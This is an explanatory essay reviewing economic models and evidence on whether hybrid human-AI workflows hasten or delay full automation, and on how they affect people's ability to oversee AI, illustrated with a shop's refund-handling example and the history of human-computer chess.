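# Does working alongside AI ease or entrench the path to full automation?

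## Hybrid work between people and AI, and the two questions about it

In a hybrid workflow, people and a machine each do part of the same piece of work. In offices the machine is now often a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to draft and summarise, and that can also take actions when given access to other software. Hybrids are much older than AI. Telephone exchanges, railways and aircraft cockpits all had them. One question about hybrids is whether half-automated work leads to full automation or holds it back. Another is whether the people who remain stay able to supervise the machine as its share of the work grows.

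*How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* (Krass, 2026) describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that treats automation as a spectrum rather than an all-or-nothing choice. In partial automation, a machine does some of a task and a person does the rest. In full automation, a task or job runs without a person doing or approving any routine step. Under this definition, a company can fully automate a task and still employ someone to audit the results.

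### One complaint, handled four ways

Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say that her new kettle arrived cracked and smoked when she plugged it in, and that she wants a refund.

Without AI, a clerk reads the message, finds the order, checks the refund policy, returns the money and writes an apology. The clerk also notices the smoke and calls the product-safety team.

The shop then buys a copilot, an AI system that suggests or drafts while a person directs each step and accepts or rejects the result. The clerk asks for a reply and gets a polite one that addresses the crack but doesn't mention smoke. The clerk has a good chance of noticing the omission, having just read the customer's message.

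The next stage is an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself towards a goal a person has set. It matches the message to the order, applies the policy, prepares the refund and drafts the letter. The clerk sees one line, "damaged on arrival, refund £30", and a button to approve it. She approves two hundred of these a day. To see the mention of smoke, she would have to open the original message, and the summary gives her no reason to. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes her even less likely to open it.

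Finally, the shop removes the button. The agent sends the letter and the money, and a manager looks at weekly totals and perhaps a sample of cases. The shop learns about the smoke if the sample includes that case, if someone has written a rule that flags the word "smoke", or if another customer's kettle catches fire.

In this example, the shop loses most of its chance of catching the fault when it moves from copilot to agent, even though a person still approves every case. Removing the clerk afterwards affects the wage bill much more than the risk.

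### Tasks, workflows and jobs

Writing the apology is a task. The workflow is all the tasks, hand-offs and decisions between the complaint's arrival and its closure. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does AI Augment Work?* for studying workflows because this exposes hidden labour, such as when the time saved by a draft is spent on checking, handling exceptions and repairing mistakes. A job is the wider bundle of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds. The clerk's job includes taking phone calls, training new staff and persuading the warehouse to pack kettles properly.

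Automating most of the tasks in a job therefore leaves some form of the job in place. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) calls automating a whole job "brutally difficult" and uses radiologists as an example. AI may read mammograms better than they do, but an American catalogue of occupations lists twenty-six other tasks for them, such as comforting a worried patient. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study predates today's language models, but much more recently the AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by Derek Thompson, said that AI still performs no job from 2022 end to end, not even customer support.

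Neither claim determines how many clerks the shop needs. If software takes over a share *p* of the hours in a job, and the person's remaining hours cannot shrink, output per person can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*), even if the software's part takes no time. This limit, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, is ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appealed to the law in May 2026, saying that when 90% of a job is automated, the last 10% expands to fill people's time. At that level of automation, the shop would keep every clerk if complaints also grew tenfold, but would need only one in ten if they stayed level. The limit disappears only at 100%, which is why the last few tasks matter so much to people who expect full automation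 to transform the economy.

### Oversight, lock-in and two ways of lacking a skill

Oversight is the ability to notice that a machine is going wrong, correct it and take the work back if necessary. A driver exercises it when her satnav directs her down a flooded lane and she uses the road signs to find another way. Wu and colleagues list four things a reviewer needs for meaningful oversight: competence, time, information and authority. The clerk with two hundred approvals a day has the authority but lacks the time and information, and she may eventually lack the competence too.

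Approving every step is only one form of oversight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat it as an extreme form that seldom lasts, because either the person starts approving without checking or a less careful competitor wins the business. They prefer oversight that can continue without step-by-step approval: audits, monitoring that calls a person in when the AI's behaviour departs from what the operator expects, automatic cut-outs, and designs that let people reverse an action.

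Lock-in is a state in which past investments, habits, contracts or rules make it hard to leave an arrangement even when a better one exists. For example, a family with ten years of photographs in one company's storage keeps buying that company's phones.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Many people who knew a dozen telephone numbers by heart in 1995 could not recite three today. Failure to acquire skill occurs when a newcomer never learns because a machine does the work they would have learned from. A pupil who has always had a calculator may never learn to estimate, and so may not notice that an answer is ten times too large. An employer who tests only its experienced staff will miss this problem. Wu and colleagues think it is serious for oversight, because the tasks easiest to hand to an agent (frequent, rule-bound, simple to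 check) are also the ones junior staff do to develop the judgement to catch an agent's mistakes.

### Two questions and four outcomes

**Does the hybrid stage change how soon full automation comes?** The alternative is for organisations to leave the work to people until a machine can do all of it. Compared with that, hybrid work could bring full automation sooner, because developers can use clerks' corrections to improve the next version of the software, and because sales of copilots pay for research on agents. It could also delay full automation if the half-automated arrangement is good enough that nobody wants to pay for more, or if contracts and regulations are written to fit it.

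**Does the hybrid stage change how well people can supervise the automation that follows?** Clerks who work beside a machine for years may learn exactly where it fails, but they may equally stop reading the messages.

Either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other.

| | People become better able to supervise | People become worse able to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation comes sooner** | Clerks' corrections improve the agent, and the shop keeps a record of its failures and a tested way to take the work back | Clerks' corrections improve the agent, while the clerks lose the habit of checking |
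| **Full automation comes later, or never** | Clerks keep the difficult cases and stay in practice | Clerks stay because a rule demands their approval, and they give it without looking |

Slower automation can be safer or worse, depending on how people use the extra time. Delay helps if they test the machine, train reviewers and prepare for failures, but not if they just press "approve" for ten years. A quick transition has its own dangers, but it might finish while the shop still employs people who remember how to handle a complaint by hand.

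Public debate focuses on the first question. Tawil, who mapped the debate over AI and jobs for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts participants by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strongly they expect new jobs to appear, neither of which concerns supervision.

### A step on the way

The plainest case for a short hybrid stage comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), call the choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them "a false choice". They argue that AI will assist people in the short run because its abilities are limited, and replace them in the long run because replacement is more competitive. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in each room, whereas a thousand robots that work alone can clean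 a thousand rooms. They also argue from history that societies rarely forgo a technology that offers a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute. Nuclear power, in their view, was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it. Mechanize's *Life after work* imagines legal systems coming to see human labour as unnecessary or even inhumane, and compares this with the end of child labour.

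The room-cleaning argument is a good argument about the direction competition pushes in, but a much weaker one about timing, because it gives no dates and leaves open whether years of assisted cleaning would make the robot arrive sooner.

In February 2026 Amodei said that software engineers were in a "centaur phase", in which a person with AI outperforms either alone, and that it might be "very brief", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. The precedent was chess, where for some years a human checking a computer's moves could beat the computer alone, until human help no longer improved the computer's play. The same month Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months. Newport, in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*,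 cites that forecast alongside a later remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, reports that Suleyman had also retreated from his forecast by June.

Amodei's own statements have shifted within months. In May, alongside his remarks on the expanding 10%, he warned that AI moves faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unfamiliar ways. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's forecasts. In November Amodei again warned that AI could replace some entry-level office jobs within five years, according to *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger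 Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026). These forecasts come from people who sell the product, but they are useful evidence of what the companies are trying to build.

### A trap

Others fear that the hybrid stage does damage while it lasts. Writers on business history describe a "hybrid trap", in which a firm puts its effort into products that mix old and new technology and is late to adopt the new one. Researchers have tested this idea on carburettor makers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves human operators to handle the hardest moments with the least practice. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's keynote to a machine-learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a "dependence spiral" in which a person uses AI for tasks they have not mastered and loses what little skill they had.

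Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is the condition of a majority of people who have lost their bargaining power because machines can replace them, and who therefore cannot improve their situation. He proposes hybrid work as a way to avoid it.

### A lasting form of work

Brynjolfsson gives strong reasons for keeping people in the work. When a machine extends what people can do, they remain indispensable and can claim a share of the proceeds. Such a machine also creates more value than one that replaces them. If Daedalus had built robots to do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure, but they would still have had clay pots and bloodletting, and no modern medicine. Brynjolfsson also gives some reasons to doubt that hybrid work will last, since the incentives favour replacement. Engineers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible, managers find it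 easy to swap a machine into an existing process, and in 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages but only 20% on long-term capital gains.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that it will. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost forty years, until their owners rebuilt them around the production line. Meanwhile, they expect more and more of people's work to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the executing stage, but that deciding and delivering resist automation in a way that better models alone will not overcome. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote,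 Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, and likens the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator.

The keynote also gives a technical reason for expecting collaboration to persist. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on the same seven tasks in ten, and a firm could then hand it those seven. But if it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, the firm can't hand it anything important. Narayanan's team measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability gained only five or ten percentage points. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) observes that a tool must be nearly flawless to work alone, but not to work with a person. Some economists add that the final stage of automation can cost more than it saves.

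The two camps disagree about how far the example of chess applies to other work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human partner now adds almost nothing to a chess computer, but they attribute this to the computer's speed, which they think matters little in most work. Amodei expects human partners to become similarly unnecessary in software engineering. If AI's reliability catches up with its accuracy, the technical case for keeping a person involved becomes much weaker. The remaining argument is that somebody must decide what is wanted and answer for the result, which may well hold in a hospital or a court but seems less convincing for a £30 refund.

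### What each kind of evidence can show

- **Economic models** can identify the costs and error rates at which a firm would profit by stopping short of full automation, though not whether real firms face them.
- **Business history** reveals how hybrid stages ended in other industries, with other machines.
- **Comparisons of trains and cars** set partly automated operation beside driverless operation in the same line of work.
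- **Studies of airline pilots** can detect what decades of supervising an autopilot do to the skill of flying by hand.
- **Clinical trials** that allocate cases at random can separate the effect of an arrangement from the character of the hospitals that chose it, for one task over a few years.
- **Experiments on skill** measure what people can do once someone takes the AI away.
- **Usage records** track what people hand over to AI, and are silent on whether they could still do it themselves.
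- **Rules that require a human reviewer**, together with studies of the reviewers, can tell us whether the person whom the law puts in the loop ever changes a decision.

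## Economic models of why firms stop at partial automation

In several recent models, a firm decides how much of a task to automate, taking the technology and its price as given. The models differ on whether partial automation is a good place to stop. In one, it is the cheapest option for many firms. In another, it may save no time, and the firm gains only when it automates the rest.

### The price of the last few percentage points

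In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) explain partial automation by the rising cost of making AI systems more accurate. Engineers can improve accuracy with more data, longer training or a larger model, but each addition helps less than the one before, so the cost rises slowly at first and then steeply. The wages saved rise more evenly. A firm should keep buying accuracy until the next improvement costs more than it saves in wages. If it reaches that point before the system is as accurate as its staff, it stops there and people do the rest. If every improvement up to that level saves more than it costs, the firm automates the task fully. If the savings would not cover the cost of the engineers, it doesn't automate at all.

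Suppose *W* is the wage bill for a task, *δ* the share of the work that a machine could in principle do, and *r* the fraction of that share it actually does. The firm's total cost is then (1 − *δr*)*W* plus the cost of the AI, and the firm picks the accuracy that minimizes this sum.

The difficulty is turning accuracy into hours saved. Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty someone must resolve to reach an answer. (Formally it is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer.) For example, a worker who sorts parts into eight equally common kinds can identify any part with three yes-or-no questions. If a camera system narrows the eight kinds to two, one question is left, and the machine has done two-thirds of the work. In general, *r* is the uncertainty the machine removes divided by the uncertainty the worker used to remove. The main support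 for equating uncertainty with working time comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of the choice.

A firm reaches full automation, *r* = 1, when the machine makes no more mistakes than the staff do now. In this model, the expensive final improvements are therefore those needed to match an ordinary employee, whose work on some tasks is well short of perfect.

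Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, software that interprets images. They took 420 tasks that depend at least partly on sight, across 263 occupations, from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They asked 3,778 people familiar with those occupations how often staff get each task wrong, and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers checked the estimates. To estimate the cost of accuracy, the team trained an image classifier under 80 combinations of difficulty, amount of data and model size.

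Their estimates show diminishing returns. For a judgement with two possible answers, a small system saves 80% of the labour, while one with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the size saves 91%. With 500 possible answers, the same two systems save 35% and 75%.

When each firm has to build its own system, about 11% of this visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. But more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small and the engineers cost the same however few workers the system replaces.

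### One system for many firms

These figures change if a supplier builds one system and sells it to every firm that has the same task. The customers share the development cost, so they can afford accuracy that no single firm could justify, and each pays for its own use. With one system for each industry group, the share of pay worth automating rises from 11% to 97%. With one system for the whole American economy, it reaches 99.6%, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points.

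Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome". Their figures support this for firms that build their own systems but suggest the opposite for firms that share them. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell shared language models to anyone at a price per use, but that few suppliers yet offer systems tailored to a particular industry. If so, many tasks remain half-automated because few companies sell such systems, and companies have a strong incentive to start.

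Task complexity still affects how much work is automated when firms share an AI system. If each industry group shared one system, AI would take over 24% of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation, because screeners sort images into a handful of categories. AI would take over only about 6% of zoologists' time, all of it through partial automation, because they may have to distinguish about 260 kinds of animal.

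Even with the widest sharing, the work in question makes up less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual. The model also holds wages, the set of tasks and the price of computing fixed, and it treats the machine's work and the person's as interchangeable. When a camera system narrows eight kinds of part to two, it has answered two of three yes-or-no questions, and the model assumes the worker can answer the third just as well as if they had worked through the first two. That may be true of sorting parts, but it is much less likely to be true of writing software.

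### When automating half the work saves nothing

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) is about work in which doing one task makes a person better at the next. Trammell calls this a learning spillover and suggests it may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of buying labour task by task.

Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it, and would need twice as long to debug code that someone else wrote. If an AI system writes the code instantly, the programmer spends eight hours debugging it, so the working day is as long as before. If the AI later learns to debug as well, all eight hours of work are automated at once. Trammell gives this example in shares of time rather than hours, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*. Trammell says a paper by Shen and Tamkin found "basically just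 that".

If coding takes *c* hours, debugging takes *d*, and unfamiliar code multiplies debugging time by *k*, automating the coding saves *c* − (*k* − 1)*d* hours. When coding and debugging take four hours each and *k* = 1.5, the programmer saves two hours, half the number of hours automated. Above *k* = 2, using the machine would lengthen the day, so the programmer keeps writing code by hand. The order of automation also matters, because a machine that could debug but not write code would save four hours immediately, provided that debugging doesn't itself teach people to write better code.

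Real jobs have more than two tasks. If machines learned the tasks of a workflow one at a time, output would stay almost flat until they mastered the last few, and then it would jump. Until then, workers would keep doing some tasks a machine could do in order to stay good at the others. Trammell expects a further gain if machines also learn from experience and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

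Flat productivity figures are poor evidence that full automation is far away, because in this model they look much the same ten years before the jump as one month before it. But they would also look the same if the machines were not very good. A better test is to measure how long people spend on work that a machine started.

Trammell's example of the programmer also matters for oversight, because someone who still writes code keeps the understanding needed to find a machine's coding mistakes. But the firm has a reason to pay for that understanding only as long as a person does the debugging.

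Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, get a similar flat-then-jump pattern from the effort of checking AI's work. They model work as a fixed sequence of steps. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last one. A firm may therefore give AI a step that people do better, just to avoid breaking up a chain.

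In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 25 minutes for the first of three steps, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. (The model uses generic units of time; minutes are for illustration.) AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first step, 30% on the second and 90% on the third. If each step is assigned separately, the best split gives the person the first two steps and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI instead does all three in a chain, it gets them all right in only about 26% of attempts, so it needs about four tries on average. But the person needs only 4 minutes to check each attempt, so the total falls to 15.6 minutes.

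As AI improves, it becomes worthwhile to automate longer chains of steps, but only at certain thresholds. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the AI succeeds at the easy step half the time. From there up to a success rate of about 92%, the firm uses AI for that step alone, and above that it uses AI for both. The returns to improving the AI shrink between thresholds and jump at each one.

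The order of the steps also affects how much a firm automates. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows made of the same four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. The firm uses no AI when the easy and hard steps alternate, but uses it for both easy steps when they are side by side.

All of this assumes a checker who never misses a failed attempt. Suppose the checker in the three-step example misses one failure in ten and never rejects good work. About 1% of the results the checker accepts are then wrong when AI does only the third step, compared with about 22% when it does all three. Having AI do all three steps saves the firm more than half its labour, but it depends far more on the attention of one person who, like the clerk approving refunds, sees only the end of the chain.

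Some evidence suggests that people already use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET with records of what users of Anthropic's AI have it do. They found that AI-executed steps were next to each other far more often than expected by chance, and that people were more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when they also gave it the neighbouring steps. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model order them. They found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order. Chaining would explain these patterns, but they might partly reflect greater enthusiasm for AI in some lines of work than in others.

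### Steps that multiply

In some work, one bad step ruins the whole result. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows only most of a recipe and a drummer who is only mostly on the beat. The economist Michael Kremer modelled such work in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

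In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. In their model, the quality of the finished product is the quality of all the steps multiplied together. Whenever a machine takes over a step, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining ones.

In an invented example, a worker has six hours for three steps, and the quality of each step equals the hours spent on it. Each machine can do any one step at quality 3 and costs 20, in the same units as output.

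| Steps done by machine | Output | Output minus cost of machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| One | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 7 |
| Two | 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 | 14 |
| Three | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | −33 |

Gans and Goldfarb use the term "bundled adoption" for cases where automating one step changes the return to automating the next, so that firms may have to automate several steps together or none, even while the machines improve smoothly. For example, a firm might lose money on one machine but profit from buying two at once. If it tries only one, it may well decide that automation doesn't pay. AT&T took most of a century to automate its telephone operators' work, which was tied to much of the rest of the business.

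In the example the firm also stops at two machines, because a worker with six hours for the one remaining step does it twice as well as the machine would. Task-by-task comparisons can also make automation look less worthwhile than it is. A free machine of quality 1, half as good as the worker initially was, would still raise output from 8 to 9, because the worker could then spend three hours on each remaining step.

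With two machines in place, an extra hour of the worker's time adds 9 to output, compared with less than 5 at the start. This is why pay can rise under partial automation. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor making the same argument in 2015, that when some steps in production become more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

A field experiment with supermarket cashiers offers some support for the idea that people do a task better when they have fewer others. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, researchers rotated cashiers between the ordinary job and one in which they scanned the shopping but did not take payment. They scanned over 10% faster when scanning was all they did. The experiment measured speed, not pay, and pay also depends on how easily the shop can find other cashiers.

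Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when the tasks in a job depend on one another, popular indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many people will lose their work. This conclusion holds only while at least one step still needs a worker. If the machine in the example became good enough and cheap enough at the third step, the worker's time would no longer add to output. A pay rise during the hybrid stage therefore does not show that the stage will last.

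### Redrawing the job

Demirer and colleagues model a short run in which a firm can change only where it uses AI. In the long run, the firm can also change which tasks make up each job, and wages adjust to the skills each new job requires.

Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's hourly wage reflects every skill the job requires, including skills not in use at that moment. Suppose one task needs skills worth £30 an hour, another needs skills worth £10, and each takes two hours. One person doing both earns £40 an hour for four hours, or £160. Two people would cost £60 and £20, or £80 in total. But the first has to explain to the second what has been done and why, and at £30 an hour, splitting the job saves money only if the explanation takes less than two hours and forty minutes. They use this to explain why professors wipe their own boards. Fetching someone cheaper in the middle of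 a lecture would cost the university more than paying a professor's rate for the chore.

AI affects both sides of this calculation. It reduces the skill needed for the steps it takes over, which makes it cheaper for one person to cover more of the work. But the same reduction in skill, along with any help AI gives with hand-overs, also makes it cheaper to divide the work. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect is larger. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, which models a job's wage as dependent on its most expert task, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces and can widen it when running the machine takes knowledge the jobholder already has.

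Oversight may suffer most in the long run. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, the person at the end of a chain of automated steps needs only the skill to check the final output, and no one needs the skills for the earlier steps. To minimise its wage bill, a firm may therefore hire a lower-paid checker who has never done the work by hand. If the AI fails, that person may be able to reject its output but can't do the work instead. The firm won't see that it has lost the ability to recover until something goes wrong, although it sees the wage savings in its accounts every month.

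### Human-computer chess and whether partial automation lasts

These models all find the best arrangement at one level of technology, so none can show that partial automation lasts as the technology improves. Demirer and colleagues, for instance, assume that every chain ends with a human check. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) is among the models that let the technology change as data accumulate.

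Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025), in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*, argue that the division of work between people and machines eventually stabilizes with people still doing some of it. In their model, a worker hands over each task as soon as the machine does it at least as well, and machines only get better, so the hand-overs eventually end. But the rule doesn't reserve any task for the worker, so if the machine catches up on every task, the process ends in full automation.

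Alpay and colleagues also cite human-computer chess teams, the precedent for Amodei's "centaur phase", though this precedent fits poorly with the idea of a lasting partnership. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played the first well-known match in which both players had computer assistance. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the programs.

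Estimates of when the human stopped adding anything tend to fall in the 2010s, but the year is uncertain because the evidence is indirect. Open tournaments were few, and a winning team might owe its success to faster hardware or a better choice of programs as much as to human judgement. A clean test would match a program against the same program with a human partner, on identical computers. It would take hundreds of games, since strong players draw so often. It is less disputed that the human did eventually stop adding anything, and even Narayanan and Kapoor accept this.

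Chess fits the case in which Li and colleagues found nearly complete automation. One program can serve every player in the world, so its developers can spread the cost of accuracy over a very large number of users. Li and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who found that the best policy was to give the AI the cases it was confident about and people the uncertain ones. With cases divided this way, showing people the AI's predictions added little, partly because people made less effort when its confidence was high. This kind of hybrid can last as long as people handle some cases better, and chess has hardly any positions left where they do.

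One reply is that chess is a poor guide to other work. Nobody is liable for a lost game, the aim never changes, and the result is an exact measure of success that is free to obtain. A hospital may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and what counts as a fair refund at a shop can change with its managers.

Liability and changing aims mean that somebody must answer for the results and somebody must decide what is wanted, but neither has to approve routine steps. A manager can set the refund policy, and the company can pay for mistakes, without a clerk looking at each case, unless the law requires it. The cost of scoring is a stronger objection than either. Without reliable scores, a developer can't cheaply train a machine to match the staff, and the firm can't tell when it does. Partial automation should therefore last longest where mistakes are slow or expensive to discover.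 A shop can check the amount of a refund against its policy in a second, but it may not find out for months whether the kettle was dangerous.

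## Economic models of the data and skills that hybrid work leaves behind

When a firm gives part of a job to a machine, the work produces data that developers can use to improve the machine. The staff get better at the tasks they still do and forget how to do the others, which newcomers may never learn. Most economic models of this process deal with either the data or the skills. The data models mostly predict that automation will keep spreading. The skill models differ on whether training will suffer, and on whether anyone should intervene if it does.

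### Workers who train their replacements

In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, each task has its own stock of data, and every unit of output adds to that stock, whether a person or a machine produced it. The data never go out of date. A machine's productivity at a task is *f* × *D*^*η*, where *D* is the task's stock of data. The constant *f* is larger for tasks where data are more useful. The exponent *η* lies between 0 and 1, and when it is higher, the benefit of extra data diminishes more slowly. At *η* = 0.2, the value in their simulations, doubling the data makes the machine about 15% more productive. Workers' productivity stays constant. Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so a machine takes over once it has enough data.

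Workers who lose a task move to the ones that remain. If machines do half of all tasks, each remaining task has twice as many workers as it would without automation, and it generates data twice as fast. Partial automation therefore speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks. Farboodi and colleagues say that labour "trains its own replacement", because machines learn these tasks from the output of the people who still do them.

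Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It measures how readily the economy uses more of one task and less of another when their relative cost changes. In a restaurant, cooking and washing up have a low *σ* because extra meals are no use without clean plates. Answering emails and answering phone calls have a high *σ* in a shop that can settle complaints equally well either way.

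Suppose machines do two tasks that are alike except that one has twice as much data. Machines are more productive at the data-rich task, and firms move capital towards or away from it depending on *σ*. Together, these effects make the data-rich task produce 2^(*ση*) times as much output as the other, and so 2^(*ση*) times as much new data. If *ση* is below 1, that is less than twice as much, and the data-poor task gradually catches up in relative terms. If *ση* is above 1, it falls further behind. With *η* = 0.2, the dividing line is *σ* = 5. The data-rich task gains about 1.3 times as much new data as the other at *σ* = 2, and four times as much at *σ* = 10.

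When data help only with the task that produced them, the main result is therefore that machines end up doing almost every task if *σ* ≤ 1/*η*. If *σ* > 1/*η*, automation can stop partway, provided that tasks also differ enough in how useful data are to them. Capital then concentrates in a few tasks where machines excel, and some tasks may go back to people. In the shop, the email software might improve so quickly that the owner spends the whole computing budget on it and leaves the phones to the clerks.

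Wages rise at first and then stagnate if machines end up doing almost everything, but they grow without limit if automation stops partway. Workers are therefore better off in the long run if the economy can easily do with less of their work, because there is then less reason to produce the data needed to automate it.

### Data that spread from task to task

A language model trained to write emails will probably also write better advertisements, though it won't drive a car any better. Farboodi and colleagues call an economy connected if every task can receive useful data from every other, directly or through a limited number of intermediate tasks. They prove that machines eventually do almost every task in a connected economy, whatever the values of *σ* and *η*. Capital may still concentrate in the data-rich tasks, but data from those tasks eventually reach the tasks with the least data, so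 no task falls too far behind to catch up.

This makes lasting partial automation look fragile in their model, since it needs both easy substitution and some break in the chain. Computer scientists still dispute how widely AI systems carry over what they learn.

Even tasks connected by shared data can remain unautomated for a long time. Farboodi and colleagues describe a "core" of tasks, such as those in software, that share data closely with one another but only weakly with the rest of the economy. Better data sharing within the core can delay automation outside it, because capital earns more in the core, so firms keep it there.

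Even where full automation is certain, its last stage is slow. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if *σ* < 1/*η*, the capital stock is fixed and there are no spillovers, the share of tasks done by people eventually shrinks as a power law in time *t*, in proportion to *t*^(−*η*/(1−*η*)). At *η* = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so the total time elapsed must grow sixteenfold for the share to halve. If people did 10% of tasks in year 10, they would still do 5% in year 160. At *η* = 0.5 they would be down to 5% by year 20. Machines could do these tasks, but people keep them because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

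Automation can be much faster in its early stage. In one simulation, it proceeds at a steady pace and slows only when machines do about 95% of tasks. In other simulations, stronger spillovers give automation a one-time boost but leave its long-run pace much the same.

The slow finish also depends on the assumption that the capital stock is fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let households invest in more machines, in a version of the model where all tasks are alike, output grows without bound within a finite time, and machines take over every task by then. The prediction of a long tail of human work is therefore less secure than the prediction of full automation, which holds in both cases.

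In this model, an hour of unaided work teaches the machine as much as an hour of work alongside it if output is the same. The hybrid stage therefore speeds automation only by raising the output of the remaining tasks. Real firms have to record work before a machine can learn from it, as some have begun to do, and a copilot that logs every correction makes this easier. The model therefore probably understates the effect of hybrid work. But it may overstate the effect by assuming that every producer can use everyone's data for free.

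Because data are free, producers also have no reason to consider how their output will help train machines later. Farboodi and colleagues find that the market therefore directs too little capital to data-poor tasks when *σ* < 1/*η*. In a simulation that includes workers, correcting this misallocation speeds up automation.

### Entry-level tasks as training

Economists who study skill tend to find the opposite mistake. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe entry-level tasks as the "curriculum" of a career. Lawyers, for example, learn to advise clients by spending years reviewing contracts. In their model, people begin as workers, gain skill from the tasks that workers do, and become managers when that makes them better off. Managers combine their skill with the technology to create new tasks. Workers' skill grows at the rate *δ*(*N*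 − *A*), where *N* is the number of tasks in the occupation, *A* is the number that machines do, and *δ* is the speed of learning.

Cheaper AI raises both *N* and *A*. Suppose an occupation has twelve tasks and machines do four, leaving people eight to learn from. When the price of AI falls, machines take over three more. People then have ten tasks to learn from if managers use the cheaper AI to invent five new ones, but only six if managers invent one.

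The number of tasks managers can invent depends on their skill, which depends on how much they were able to learn as juniors. The same technology at the same price can therefore support two different economies. In the high-learning economy, people remain workers for a long time because they are still improving. Skilled workers are plentiful, which keeps their wages down and gives firms less reason to replace them. In the low-learning economy, people move into management almost at once. The shortage of workers pushes up wages, so firms automate more and the next cohort has even less to learn from.

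Cheaper AI improves the high-learning economy but worsens the low-learning one. In the extreme case, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", machines do all the entry-level work, learning stops, and everyone is a manager from the first day with only a beginner's skill.

Two such economies are possible mainly where people learn a lot from their work. Where they learn little, there may be only one outcome at each price. The model also doesn't determine which economy a country ends up in. Afrouzi and colleagues compare economies that have already settled, and they don't trace how an economy changes after AI arrives.

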